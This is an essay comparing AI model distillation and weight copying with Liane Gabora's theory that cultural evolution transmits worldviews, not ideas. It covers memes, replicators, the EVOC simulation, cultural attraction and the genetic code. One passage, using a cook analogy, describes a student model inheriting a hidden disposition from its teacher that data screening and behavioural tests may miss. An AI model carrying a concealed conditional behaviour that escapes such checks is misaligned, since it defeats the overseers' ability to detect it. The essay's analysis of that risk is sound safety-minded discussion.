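# Distillation between AI systems and the Lamarckian inheritance of internal models in cultural evolution theory

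## Background: evolution in culture, and training one AI model from another

Cultural evolution is the study of how skills, beliefs and techniques change as people learn them from one another, using ideas from biology. In distillation, developers train an AI model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The two subjects have mostly separate literatures, but in both it isn't obvious what one learner has acquired from another. In *Modeling Cultural Dynamics* (2008), the psychologist Liane Gabora took the unusual view that what evolves in human culture is people's internal models of the world, not the ideas and artefacts those models produce.

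A cook can leave a younger colleague a product, a procedure or an understanding. A dish is a product, which the colleague can eat or serve but do little else with. A recipe is a procedure, which lets the colleague make the dish again and again, but the colleague will be stuck the first time it calls for leeks and the market has none. Spending years together in the kitchen can give the colleague an understanding of cooking. The colleague then knows what the leeks add to the dish, can replace them with something else, and will eventually cook things that neither of them ever wrote down.

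(Boats show the gap between a product and a procedure too. In a comment on the *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, a meeting of researchers in the field, the example is the kayak. For most of its history builders copied kayaks from other kayaks, whereas a modern plastic one comes off a production line that works from instructions.)

What people pass on is separate from the channel they use, so knowing the channel doesn't tell you what was learned. In *Evolution and Memes*, Blackmore (2001) imagines someone who invents a recipe for pumpkin soup and passes it on to relatives and friends by demonstration, on a piece of paper, over the phone, by fax or e-mail, or (with difficulty) by letting them taste the soup and work out how to cook it. The recipe is the same in each case. People can also learn different things through the same channel. Two apprentices can watch the same cook, and one learns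 a sequence of hand movements while the other learns why the onions go in first.

### Culture as something that evolves

Most researchers in cultural evolution use a definition of culture close to the one Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd gave in 2005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reports their definition as information that can affect how individuals behave and that they acquire from other members of their species through social learning, which includes teaching and imitation. Social learning is any learning that other individuals influence. Researchers usually contrast it with individual learning, in which someone learns by dealing with the world directly. The line between them is blurry, because a person experimenting alone in a kitchen is still using vegetables that generations of farmers bred and a stove that somebody else designed.

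In *Towards a unified science of cultural evolution*, Mesoudi, Whiten and Laland (2005) use "information" to include ideas, knowledge, beliefs, values, skills and attitudes. That covers both the recipe and the skill a cook gains from years in the kitchen, so the standard definition leaves open which of them people mainly pass on.

Cultural evolution theory applies to culture a pattern that Darwin described in organisms: individuals vary, some of the differences affect which individuals survive and reproduce (selection), and offspring tend to resemble their parents in those respects (inheritance). The resemblance need not come from genes, and Darwin thought the pattern also held for the words of a language. Mesoudi and colleagues collect evidence that culture has all three features. For variation, they point to the 4.7 million patents issued in the United States since 1790 and the roughly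 6,800 languages people speak. Selection happens because ideas and artefacts compete for limited attention and memory, and archaeologists can see one type of artefact become common as its rivals become rare. The evidence for inheritance includes field studies of how skills and beliefs pass from person to person in traditional societies, and studies of how children learn from others.

Over the years, a home cook learns many recipes, finds most too fussy or bland to repeat, and makes a few over and over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as similar to natural selection but not identical, because a recipe succeeds partly when a cook who already knows it keeps using it, and not only when it spreads to more people.

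Cultural inheritance also has more sources than genetic inheritance. Human genes come only from parents but, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the subject notes, cultural information also comes from teachers, peers, books and the internet. A learner can therefore have a very large number of cultural "parents", including some it has never met.

Dawkins (1976), in *The Selfish Gene*, made the stronger claim that culture has its own replicators. A replicator is a unit of information that produces copies of itself, sometimes with errors, and whose properties affect how many copies there are. Genes are the familiar example. Dawkins proposed the word "meme" for cultural replicators, such as tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots, and held that successful replicators of either kind have the same qualities. Longevity is how long a copy lasts, and Dawkins thought it mattered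 fairly little for any single copy (the "Auld Lang Syne" in one person's head lasts as long as that person). Fecundity, the rate at which new copies appear, matters much more. You could estimate a popular tune's fecundity by counting the people who whistle it.

The remaining quality, copying-fidelity, is how much of the original survives in the copy. Dawkins admitted to being "on shaky ground" here, because people who pass on an idea usually change it, as he had done with the biologist Robert Trivers's ideas in the same book. He suggested defining the meme more narrowly. The meme of Darwin's theory would then be whatever everyone who understands the theory has in common, which by definition excludes differences in how they represent it.

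That definition preserves fidelity by setting aside what each person connects a theory to and would do with it next. These may differ a good deal between people, and the differences look a lot like what separates an understanding from a recipe. The definition is therefore less useful for thinking about the cook's apprentice.

Even people who accept the idea of memes have disagreed about where memes exist. In 1975 the anthropologist F. T. Cloak distinguished the cultural instructions in people's heads from the behaviour and technology those instructions produce. Dawkins later restricted memes to brains, and later still wrote of them passing between brains, books and computers. Blackmore counts information as a meme wherever it is stored, as long as it can be copied from there.

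Most researchers in the field work without deciding whether culture has replicators. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few researchers outside memetics believe that cultural replicators are widespread, and Mesoudi and colleagues point out that Darwin developed his theory without knowing about genes. Gabora's rejection of memes is therefore not unusual. *How Does Culture Evolve?* (Gabora, 2024) defines evolution as change that is cumulative, adaptive and open-ended, a definition that leaves open both the mechanism and whether replicators are involved.

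### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

A neural network takes in numbers that represent something, such as the words of a question or the pixels of a photograph, and multiplies and adds them many times to produce other numbers. In a language model, the output is a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The model writes by picking one of these words or pieces, adding it to the text and running the calculation again.

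The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. They determine what the network does with any input, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of AI models, describes them as capturing what a model has learned. A new network usually starts with random weights, so its output is noise. During training, a program compares the network's output on each batch of examples with the output it should have produced, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves the weights slightly that way. After many of these corrections over an enormous amount of text, the network produces fluent language.

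Nobody writes a fact or a rule into the network, and typically no single weight holds the recipe for pumpkin soup. The effect of each example spreads across many weights, which also serve many other purposes. Gabora describes human memory in somewhat similar terms, as a distributed store in which ideas are stored together and keep combining. This loose resemblance is part of what makes it tempting to compare minds and models.

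Pretraining, the first long stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and few organisations can afford it. Everyone else tends to start from an already trained model, called a base model. Fine-tuning is further training that begins from the base model's weights, usually on a much smaller and more specific body of data, such as a hospital's radiology reports. It works the same way as pretraining, except that the network has already learned a great deal when it starts.

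For a fine-tuned model, there is a natural line between what it started with and the changes it acquired during its own training. Families of such models have become very large. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, notes that Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosted more than three million models by 2026, and that most descend from a few foundation models.

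### Two routes from one model to another

One way to make an AI model from another is to train it to imitate the other's outputs. The developer runs the existing model, the teacher, on a large set of inputs and records its outputs, which may be probabilities or finished text. The developer then trains a second model, the student, to produce the same or similar outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named this distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They had large, cumbersome models that performed well, and wanted small ones that needed little enough computation to offer to many users.

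Training the student doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. The student can differ from the teacher in size and internal design, and its developer may only be able to send the teacher questions. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, calls this social learning. In this sense of the term, which comes from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, the learner uses its own learning mechanisms to rebuild a competence from another's behaviour, much as the apprentice cook does.

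The other way is to copy the weights. This is as simple as copying a file, whereas a cook can't duplicate their brain and give someone the copy. Copying requires access to the weights, which some developers keep private. Others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download freely (*International AI Safety Report 2025*). An exact copy behaves like the original under the same conditions and contains everything the original did, including things nobody has noticed. Developers then usually fine-tune the copy. They may also merge it with a related model, most simply by averaging the two sets of weights.

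Some work combines the two routes. In one paper, Hinton and colleagues distilled large models into small ones and also trained specialist models that each began with a copy of a generalist's weights. A teacher and a student can also come from the same base model. The student then resembles its teacher in many ways before the teaching starts, and it takes some care to distinguish that resemblance from what the student learned from the teacher's outputs.

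### What the learner inherits, and through which channel

Distillation passes on a model's outputs, and copying passes on its weights. Both are channels, and as the soup recipe showed, a channel is distinct from what is inherited through it. Outputs are therefore not equivalent to dishes, nor weights to understanding. It isn't obvious what a student model inherits from a teacher's outputs. It might learn to reproduce particular answers, pick up a general method for reaching them, or come to resemble the teacher internally in ways that affect how it handles inputs the teacher never demonstrated.

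Hinton and colleagues made a related point when they introduced distillation. They wrote that people tend to equate a trained model's knowledge with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how a model of a different form could hold the same knowledge. They preferred to think of knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, two models with very different weights could hold the same knowledge. But the mapping covers every possible input, and any set of recorded outputs is a finite sample of it.

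Gabora's theory addresses inheritance of this kind, but among people. In the 2008 paper, internal models evolve through "a Lamarckian process involving exchange of innovation protocols". In Lamarckian inheritance, acquired changes pass on to others. A protocol is, roughly, a common code that lets one party use another's innovations. The sentence appears almost unchanged in *How Creative Should Creators Be To Optimize the Evolution of Ideas?* (2009) and in Gabora and Leijnen's *The Relationship between Creativity, Imitation, and Cultural Diversity* (2013). These papers concern a computer simulation of culture. Its agents are small neural networks, but they represent people who invent actions and imitate their neighbours.

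All three papers appeared before Hinton and colleagues named distillation. One can therefore ask whether Gabora's theory supports a comparison between distillation and the exchange of innovation protocols, but the comparison is not a result of the theory. Existing evolutionary accounts of AI models draw on other parts of evolutionary theory. Le uses models of when copying is beneficial and when it loses knowledge, and Gilestro uses population genetics.

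The question is whether a student that trains on a teacher's outputs inherits only the ability to produce similar outputs, or also part of the internal model that generated them. The answer matters for safety because a model can have a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. Suppose the older cook serves questionable fish whenever the delivery is late, and the apprentice has absorbed this habit along with everything else. The apprentice's plates will still be fine on nights when the delivery is on time.

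An inspector could read the recipes before the apprentice sees them, or taste what the apprentice cooks afterwards. Similarly, developers can screen the data a teacher model produces or test how the student model behaves. Both methods check outputs, but they can fail for different reasons. Screening can miss a problem that never appears in the data, just as the recipes may never mention fish. Testing can miss behavior that appears only under certain conditions, just as the tasting may fall on a night when the delivery came on time.

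## The claim that culture passes on worldviews and not ideas

The apprentice who picks up the older cook's habit with late fish has inherited something that none of the recipes contained. In Gabora's theory, people inherit worldviews, and a habit like this is part of one. The 2024 chapter includes in a worldview someone's beliefs, attitudes and ideas, their practical and factual knowledge, and their habitual ways of thinking and acting. *Ideas are Not Replicators but Minds Are* (Gabora, 2004) gives the fullest argument that worldviews evolve and individual ideas don't. It keeps Dawkins's assumption that something in culture replicates, but rejects memes as the replicator.

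### From coded replicators to worldviews

Longevity, fecundity and fidelity describe a successful replicator but don't explain what kind of structure could be one. Gabora takes an answer from the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how a machine could build another machine like itself. He concluded that the machine needs coded instructions for building itself and has to use them in two ways. It follows the instructions to build the new machine. It also copies them, without following them, and puts the copy inside the new machine so that it can build a third. Living things use DNA in both ways. An animal's cells copy its DNA when they make eggs or sperm, and an embryo's cells use the DNA to make the proteins its body needs. Gabora calls anything that works like this a coded replicator.

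The next premise is that ideas and artefacts don't work this way. People do interpret a new idea by relating it to what they already know, which slightly changes both the idea and that knowledge. But the idea contains no instructions for making more ideas like itself. A recipe for pumpkin soup, for example, contains instructions only for making soup. Gabora's own example is a musical score, which encodes a performance but not how to make more scores. Gabora compares cultural transmission to a radio signal, which keeps its structure on the way to the receiver without reproducing.

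A defender of memes will point out that people copy recipes, and that DNA also needs a cell to copy itself. Gabora anticipates this and replies that the problem is that ideas have no self-building code for brains to use, not that they depend on brains. That's true, but it only matters if you accept von Neumann's standard. Dawkins's standard is looser, and a recipe that can be photocopied easily meets it.

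Even if no idea is a coded replicator, there might be replicators of a cruder kind. Gabora finds a model for them in the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of how life began, before there was a genetic code. The theory starts with a mixture of chain-like molecules, some of which speed up the reactions that form others. As the number of kinds of molecule grows, the number of possible reactions between them grows faster, so eventually the mixture may contain a set in which each molecule forms with the help of another member. Together the molecules make more of the set, though none makes itself. If a droplet containing them grows and splits, each half that has at least one of every kind can continue the process. The halves won't be identical, and they may inherit any change to the parent's molecules. Gabora calls such a set a primitive replicator, but concedes that whether it counts as one depends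 on how much fidelity the term requires.

Gabora finally argues that a worldview is also a primitive replicator. It consists of memories and concepts that bring one another to mind, instead of molecules that help to form one another. A child might learn the word "deep" from the deep blue sea and later hear "deep in love" and "deep-fried zucchini", so the concept connects parts of life that have little else in common. Once associations link all the ideas in a mind, directly or indirectly, the mind can use any of them to recall or reinterpret others. Over the years, what adults say and do around a child helps a similar network form in the child. The worldview has then reproduced, very roughly and gradually, and Gabora concludes that it is the basic unit of cultural evolution.

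The comparison is weakest on reproduction. When a droplet splits, the offspring gets some of the parent's molecules, whereas a child gets none of the parent's memories. The way ideas evoke each other may explain how a single mind forms a coherent whole. But a child's brain has to build a second network from what it sees and hears, and nothing in the chemistry corresponds to that. Copying an AI model's weights would be closer to what the droplet does. So the early-life comparison makes it plausible that inheritance can work without a code, but it isn't evidence that minds inherit from each other this way.

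Gabora and Mike Steel have since developed the comparison into a mathematical theory that describes interacting individuals as self-sustaining networks of this kind. In *Cumulative, Adaptive, Open-ended Change through Self-Other Reorganization*, Gabora and Steel (2024) reply to Zachar and colleagues, whose critique of the theory they attribute to misunderstandings.

### Changing a tyre and arguing about trade

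Another way to defend ideas as the units of culture is to compare them to genes. A single gene can't replicate alone, but biologists can treat it as a replicator because it is always copied with the rest of the genome. Perhaps ideas can be treated as replicators too, because they are passed on with the worldviews they belong to.

Gabora replies that people can express one part of a worldview without the rest. When you explain to someone how to change a tyre, you don't also tell them your favourite ghost story or play them a piano concerto. The situation has "sliced through" your worldview and exposed only the part that deals with tyres. Gabora therefore treats explanations, paintings and gestures as evidence about the worldviews behind them.

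This is a good argument against the comparison with genes, but it also limits what anyone could inherit, because the learner sees only part of the worldview. Someone who listens carefully to you explain how to change a tire might work out why you loosen the nuts before you jack up the car, and perhaps that you think people should be able to fix things for themselves, but they won't learn much about your taste in music. If a worldview passes from one person to another at all, it does so over a great many such exchanges, and what the learner picks up from them may not add up to the original.

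In the other example, Ann argues that free trade is good. Bill thinks the argument is flawed and comes away more convinced that free trade is bad. Gabora's reading is that the structure of Ann's argument has spread even though its conclusion hasn't, because Bill had to take in the web of assumptions that made the argument seem worth making. An opinion poll would miss this and record Ann's influence on Bill as negative.

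It's a good example of influence that doesn't show up as agreement, but it is weaker evidence that people inherit worldviews, because a memeticist can say that the meme was the structure of the argument and that Bill picked it up. Some sign that Bill had started to think in Ann's way about subjects she never mentioned would favour Gabora. Suppose a month later Bill is arguing about immigration and, without noticing, weighs the gains to consumers against the losses to particular workers, just as Ann did for trade. Bill would then have acquired something that generates arguments, and not only a copy of Ann's argument.

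### What people inherit and how it reaches them

In Gabora's account, ideas do spread between people, but nobody passes on a whole worldview at once. Worldviews evolve "idea by idea", always through something that other people can observe, such as speech, behaviour or an artefact. The learner then builds their own model. *The Creative Process of Cultural Evolution* (Gabora, 2018) describes how children take fragments of what was once an adult's worldview and expose them to different experiences and a different body, so each child ends up with a unique model. Many people contribute to it, although parents and teachers may contribute the most.

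Few people would deny that learners build their own models from what they observe. The contentious claim is that the new model resembles the old ones, and does so because of where the learner's material came from. Gabora quotes a definition by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that makes both requirements explicit: Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in some relevant respects and X helped to produce Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity. Gabora agrees that replication involves both resemblance and causation, but prefers to keep "replicate" as a verb. Both are hard to check in people because nobody can directly compare the models in two people's heads.

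### EVOC, where only actions are visible

In a simulation, researchers can inspect the agents' internal states. Gabora's simulation is called EVOC, for "evolution of culture". In the version that Gabora and Leijnen describe, a hundred agents occupy a grid whose edges wrap around, and each interacts with its four nearest neighbours. An agent has six body parts (two arms, two legs, a head and hips), and each part can stay still, move left or move right, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible actions. An equation scores each action for how well it would attract a mate.

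An agent's neural network has nodes for the body parts and for more abstract features such as movement and symmetry. In every round, the agent either imitates or invents. To imitate, it goes through its neighbours in random order until it finds an action that scores better than its own, and copies it. To invent, it changes its current action, usually in about one body part, and keeps the change if the score goes up.

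Two learned rules of thumb guide the alterations, so they aren't completely random. When an agent finds a better-scoring action, the program raises its probability of moving each body part by 0.1 if the new action involves more movement than the old one, and lowers it by 0.1 if it involves less. The other rule does something similar for symmetry, such as arms that move in opposite directions. An agent with some experience therefore tends to invent actions like those that have worked before. Its neighbours can't copy this tendency because, according to *How Creative Should Creators Be To Optimize the Evolution of Ideas?*, they can observe and imitate only the action the agent is currently performing.

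The rules can spread anyway, because agents update them after imitating as well as after inventing. Suppose an agent has learned to favour movement and symmetry, and a motionless neighbour copies its action. The neighbour's score improves, so its rules shift towards movement and symmetry too. The neighbour has rebuilt part of the other agent's internal model from that agent's output, much like what Gabora thinks children do.

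But this depends on where the neighbour started. Suppose instead that it was already moving five body parts, lopsidedly, and then copied a symmetrical action that uses only four. If symmetry matters enough for the score to rise, the program will lower the neighbour's probability of movement. The two agents now perform the same action, and have learned opposite lessons about movement from their separate histories. Someone watching them couldn't tell until the next time they invented something. (In some of the experiments, certain agents only ever imitate. Whatever rules they pick up never affect what they do.)

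Agents can also arrive at the same rules without learning from each other, because the same equation scores everyone's actions. So even with full access to two agents' internal models, finding matching rules wouldn't be enough to show that one agent inherited them from the other.

Gabora and Leijnen's experiments measure how good and how varied the agents' actions are, and weren't designed to test whether the rules spread. They write that EVOC incorporates the evolution of internal models "in part", by letting agents have several interacting needs, but in both papers' experiments the agents have only the need to attract mates. The agents' internal models are also much simpler than a worldview. They contain a few adjustable tendencies and some concepts that the programmers supplied, and nothing like the web of associations in the 2004 argument. In the 2024 chapter, Gabora calls EVOC a vast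 simplification that may or may not have direct bearing on human societies.

One set of results in that chapter does fit the theory. When agents never invented, there was nothing to imitate and culture didn't evolve. When they always invented and never imitated, actions improved, but less efficiently than with a mixture, because good actions didn't spread. This supports Gabora's claim that a theory of culture has to explain where new ideas come from. But that claim would be equally true if agents inherited only actions from their neighbours. One could test whether they inherit more by letting newcomers imitate agents that had learned different rules, then stopping the imitation and checking whether the newcomers' inventions differed in the same way.

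### Whether anything in culture has to replicate

The 2004 argument is that ideas are not what evolves because they are not replicators. This requires a further premise, that only replicators can be the units of an evolutionary process. Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson rejected this kind of premise in *Five Misunderstandings about Cultural Evolution* (2008), arguing that replicators are sufficient for natural selection but not necessary for it.

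Their evidence was an earlier mathematical model by Henrich and Boyd, which represents a belief as a number between 0 and 1. At 0, a person believes the moon has emotions and its colour expresses its mood. At 1, the person believes the moon is a big rock and its colour comes from refracted light. Beliefs in between are harder to think, so over time they shift towards one end or the other. Nothing in the model replicates itself, but the population still changes cumulatively.

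Gabora (2011), in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, objected to the model's psychology. Henrich and colleagues had admitted that it would be odd to believe the moon's colour is 23% due to its emotions and 77% due to refraction. Gabora thinks people don't hold such beliefs, and that their ideas tend to become more complicated with time, whereas the model makes them simpler. A single number also leaves out how ideas stored together in memory change one another.

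Gabora also accused Henrich and colleagues of confusing cumulative change with natural selection, and reversed their formula: replicators are necessary for natural selection, but not sufficient. The two sides mean different things by the term. Gabora, following von Neumann, reserves it for processes that run on a self-building code and don't pass on acquired changes, whereas the model of Henrich and Boyd has no such code. (Whether culture needs selection in any sense is a separate dispute.)

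The psychological criticism seems fair, but it doesn't supply the missing premise. One coherent example, even a crude one, is enough to show that a population can evolve without replicators. If that's possible, ideas might evolve without being replicators, and the 2004 argument hasn't ruled them out. Gabora's 2011 paper puts much less weight on replication. It describes worldviews as evolving through "transformation of all", in which people keep changing one another and no worldview has to replicate at another's expense.

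The case for worldviews therefore needs another argument, and Gabora offers one about ancestry. Someone once made a couch with a seat shaped like a Scrabble ledge and pillows shaped like letters. If artefacts are what evolve, there seems to be no objective way to say whether it descended from couches or from Scrabble, or whether the answer would change if Scrabble's inventor had been thinking of chairs when designing the ledge for the letters. The puzzle largely disappears if the couch is just something that a person who knew about furniture and board games came up with.

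That does seem a better way to think about the couch. But the designer's worldview also has an ancestry, which is much messier because it includes everyone who ever influenced the designer. Treating worldviews as the units means we don't have to sort artefacts into family trees, but nobody could draw a family tree for a worldview.

### Similar minds without copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that copying explains much of culture. His *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture* (1996) describes long causal chains in which thoughts lead to public things like speech and buildings, which lead to further thoughts in other people. Each link normally transforms what passes through it, and exact replication is the special case of zero transformation.

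Traditions can still be stable if the changes tend to go in the same direction. Sperber uses the term "attractors" for the points where versions gather. Near an attractor, changes are small and tend to cancel out, which can look like copying. People who retell a folktale may each reconstruct it differently and still end up close to one standard version because that version is the easiest to remember. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) entry on cultural attraction also gives the example of dry stone walls, which people build in many parts of the world. Every stone poses a new problem, so a beginner can't get far by imitation and instruction alone, and learns much of the skill by working with gravity and the shapes of the available stones.

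Gabora welcomes the idea that children acquire their views through many influences without copying any of them, but sees a difficulty in it, because physical things also influence each other and settle into stable states, and nobody calls that evolution. To resolve this, Gabora proposes that the influences shape a worldview, which can reproduce without copying because it is a primitive replicator.

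Sperber's account also creates a problem for Gabora's claim, however. If two wallers think alike because they've both spent years dealing with gravity and limestone, then neither got that way of thinking from the other, even if one taught the other. Attraction can produce the resemblance that Gabora would explain by inheritance. Sperber made a related point against memes in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), where he argued that very similar items can form a causal chain without being a case of memetic inheritance. The same is true of worldviews. In EVOC, the shared scoring equation can produce resemblance in the way that gravity and limestone do for the wallers.

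How much this matters depends on how strong attraction is compared with other processes. In Henrich and Boyd's model, selection alone determined the final outcome even when attraction was also at work. Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, traced that result to the assumption that attraction is deterministic, and argued that both processes affect the outcome if attraction is probabilistic. According to the OECS entry, researchers now commonly agree that both can play a role, but debate their relative importance and how they fit together. Neither side has shown how much of one person's worldview comes from any other particular person.

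### How similar two worldviews have to be

Gabora says that a child's worldview will have "some likeness" to those of its parents and others, and that it counts as a replicant of them if we don't apply the fidelity requirement too strictly. It's hard to know what would be too strict. For example, if two people agree that food should be simple but disagree about every dish, it's unclear whether they have the same worldview about food.

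Mathieu Charbonneau and Pierrick Bourrat argue in *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution* (2021) that this difficulty affects every claim about faithful transmission in culture. How faithful a copy is depends on how finely you describe it. Almost every version of a recipe is a perfect copy if you describe it only as "pumpkin soup", but almost none are if you describe it down to the gram. In *Grains of description in biological and cultural transmission*, they explain that biologists mostly avoid the problem because organisms transmit genotypes, which provide a natural level at which to compare parent and offspring. Culture has no distinction between genotype and phenotype, so researchers have to choose a level themselves.

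For example, nothing passed between Ann and Bill if you compare their conclusions, but a lot may have if you compare the considerations they think relevant. Gabora's reading of the example is reasonable, but it relies on choosing the description under which something spread. Dawkins did much the same when he redefined the meme to preserve its fidelity. A worldview includes nearly everything a person knows and believes, so there are far more descriptions to choose from than for soup.

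If Charbonneau and Bourrat are right that there seems to be no fact about fidelity independent of a researcher's framework, then whether two people share a worldview has no single answer. A comparative question is easier to answer. A researcher can choose a level of description in advance, give an apprentice and their teacher an ingredient that neither has cooked before, and ask whether the apprentice handles it more like the teacher than like other equally good cooks. The other cooks are needed because good cooks may arrive at the same solution independently. For the same reason, the apprentices would have to start out alike and differ only in whose cooking they had watched.

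## Innovation protocols: shared codes for exchange, or methods for producing ideas

In Gabora's account, worldviews evolve through many small exchanges of "innovation protocols" between people. Gabora seems to have adapted the term from *Collective evolution and the genetic code* (Vetsigian, Woese and Goldenfeld, 2006), which Gabora cites for this process. To explain why almost all living things share one genetic code, Vetsigian and colleagues proposed that the code had served early cells as an "innovation-sharing protocol". Their protocol is what makes sharing possible, whereas Gabora's seems to be the thing people share, which would make for a different theory.

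### How one genetic code could have won

A cell reads a gene in groups of three chemical letters called codons. The genetic code is the set of rules for reading genes. It matches most of the 64 codons to 20 amino acids, which the cell strings together to make a protein, and the few remaining codons mean "stop".

Cells sometimes take in genes from cells that aren't their parents, a process called horizontal gene transfer. If a cell takes in a gene for a useful protein from a neighbour with the same genetic code, it will make the same protein. If the two codes differ over one codon, the recipient will insert the wrong amino acid wherever that codon occurs, and the protein may not work. Even one wrong amino acid can do serious harm, as a single substitution in haemoglobin does in sickle-cell disease.

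How similar the codes have to be depends on how much error the protein can tolerate. Similarly, a tablespoon is 20 millilitres in Australia and 15 in Britain, which won't matter for pumpkin soup but might for a cake. Vetsigian and colleagues think early proteins had to tolerate errors because cells translated genes so loosely that one gene produced a family of similar proteins. This tolerance would also have let genes pass between cells with rather different codes.

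Codes become more alike partly because common codes have an advantage. A useful gene spreads most easily among cells with the same code, so cells with a common code have access to more innovations than cells with a rare one. They adapt faster and take over places where the others live, which makes their code even more common. The only stable outcome is a single code everywhere, though it needn't be the best one.

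Gene transfer can also make codes more alike, because a cell that takes in a useful gene from a cell with a slightly different code benefits more from it if its own code shifts towards the donor's. After many transfers in all directions, the codes end up close together. Vetsigian and colleagues add that parts of the translating machinery, such as the molecules that match codons to amino acids, may also have passed between cells, which would mean that the cells were exchanging parts of the protocol itself.

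### Two simulations

Vetsigian and colleagues' computer model tests only whether gene transfer makes populations' genetic codes more similar. Eighty populations start with the same randomly generated code. At each step, the program picks a recipient population and a random donor, and adjusts the recipient's genes as if 40% of its genome had come from the donor. It then tries reassigning single codons to different amino acids, and keeps the first change that doesn't lower the recipient's fitness. Finally, it lets the genes adapt to the resulting code. A comparison run starts the same way but has no transfer.

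The codes drifted apart at first with or without transfer, but with transfer they then came back together until they were nearly identical. They also became much better at limiting the damage from misreadings, because codons that differ by one letter came to stand for similar amino acids. Convergence is certain only when the share of a genome that comes from others is above a threshold. The program keeps the number of populations fixed, so none can displace another, and the model doesn't test the argument from popularity.

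In this model only genes move between populations, and the codes change in response. *Horizontal transfer of code fragments between protocells* (Froese, Campos and colleagues, 2018) instead simulates protocells, simple precursors of cells, exchanging the code itself. Each protocell's code is a small neural network that takes in a codon and outputs a description of an amino acid. The networks start with random weights and at first encode only a few amino acids. The program repeatedly picks a donor and a receiver, passes on ten of the donor's codon assignments, and adjusts the receiver's network to fit them. Occasionally an assignment changes during transfer, which introduces new amino acids. The protocells don't die or reproduce, and the program never scores their fitness.

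The codes became more alike anyway, but after 100,000 transfers, the codes of two protocells still differed at about 17 of the 64 codons on average over 50 runs. The difference was still shrinking, so it's unclear how similar exchange alone would have made them. Among the codes that used all 20 amino acids, the most error-resistant were about as resistant as the real genetic code.

Froese and colleagues borrowed this design from research on how languages evolve, where simulated learners pick up a language from a small sample of what others say. The design also closely resembles distillation, since one network learns from a sample of another's inputs and outputs and comes to compute a similar mapping. So a protocol can spread through examples of its use alone, much as children learn their first language.

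### What Gabora's wording supports

"Exchange of innovation protocols" can mean that people use protocols as common codes for exchanging innovations, or that they pass on the protocols themselves as methods for producing new ideas. The second reading is a much stronger claim about inheritance, because two people can share a code and use it only to exchange finished ideas.

Gabora's wording suggests that the protocols themselves are transferred. In the 2011 paper, Gabora writes that the earliest life evolved through "horizontal (or lateral) transfer of innovation protocols", and also calls this "communal exchange". Gabora uses nearly the same words in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change* (2013) and *Cultural Evolution as Distributed Computation* (2013). "Transfer of protocols" would be an odd way to describe transfer by means of protocols.

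It doesn't follow that the protocols are methods for producing ideas. The 2011 paper's cultural example of communal exchange is giving directions to someone you meet on the street. Directions are a procedure, but they only help the stranger find one place. The word "protocols" is absent elsewhere. *Evolutionary Approaches to Creativity* (2011) and *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) both have "communal exchange of innovations", and in *A Communal Exchange-based Framework for Cultural Evolution* (Gabora, 2015) the things exchanged are "components". Gabora seems to treat these phrases as equivalent. If so, the claim is looser than either reading, and means only that individuals pass on useful things they have come up with, which may include methods.

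The first reading also conflicts with Gabora's claim that communal exchange doesn't require "a self-assembly code (such as the genetic code)", because the genetic code is exactly what Vetsigian and colleagues meant by an innovation-sharing protocol. Gabora also associates the genetic code with the end of communal exchange and the start of natural selection. In Vetsigian and colleagues' account, a universal code first led to a period when cells exchanged genes more freely than ever, and separate Darwinian lineages came later.

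Part of this conflict comes from using "code" in two senses. The self-assembly code, as von Neumann described it, corresponds to a whole genome, whereas the genetic code is only the table for reading one. People have no instructions for building a mind, but they still need a common language to give each other directions. Gabora's argument against self-assembly codes in culture therefore doesn't rule out shared codes such as languages.

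The best support for the second reading comes from the rest of the theory. Worldviews include habitual ways of thinking, so methods are among the things that could spread. In the 2024 chapter, Gabora imagines the first people whose minds had become integrated enough to connect ideas from distant parts of life. Such a person might have set off the same change in others by telling stories that contained fragments of this structure and prompting listeners to ask questions and make connections, which would pass on a way of producing ideas. This is a conjecture about events at least 30,000 years ago, and nobody can check what the listeners learned.

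### Languages, numerals and experiments

Spoken language fits the first reading well. An explanation in Portuguese of how to make pumpkin soup is of little use to someone who speaks only Finnish. A widely spoken language gives its speakers access to more people's ideas, which is a good reason to learn it, and a common genetic code has a similar advantage. But the pressure to converge on one language is weaker than the pressure to converge on one genetic code, because people can speak several languages.

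Writing is a code too, since the writer and the reader must know the same script. But people who learn to write often also learn to make lists, cross things out, and work through arguments too long to hold in their heads, and these habits help them produce ideas. A person can know the script well enough to read shop signs without having any of these habits.

The code and the method are easier to tell apart in arithmetic. Two shopkeepers who both know the numerals can check each other's bills. If one also teaches the other long multiplication, the learner can work out that 47 × 36 is 1,692, and can multiply numbers that neither has multiplied before. The method still depends on the code, however. You can write the answer in Roman numerals as MDCXCII, but you can't multiply Roman numerals in columns.

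Long multiplication is a rather modest way of producing ideas, because the question already fixes the answer. The controlled experiment is a better example. A baker who wonders why the bread came out heavy can make two loaves that differ only in the amount of salt. An apprentice who learns to change one thing at a time can then discover things about bread that the baker doesn't know. The method works just as well for two bakers who share no language, although they'd need one to compare results. It isn't a shared code, so it counts as an innovation protocol only if the term means a method for producing ideas.

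People clearly pass on some methods like this. These examples don't show whether people only add methods to a mind that already works in the normal human way, or also get some of its basic workings from one another.

### Heyes on mills and grist

Cecilia Heyes, whose definition of social learning Le applies to distillation, calls the contents of culture "grist" and the mental processes that work on them "mills". Heyes argues that people get some of the mills from each other, as well as the grist, and calls these mills "cognitive gadgets". A common view is that people get only the grist from each other and the mills from their genes.

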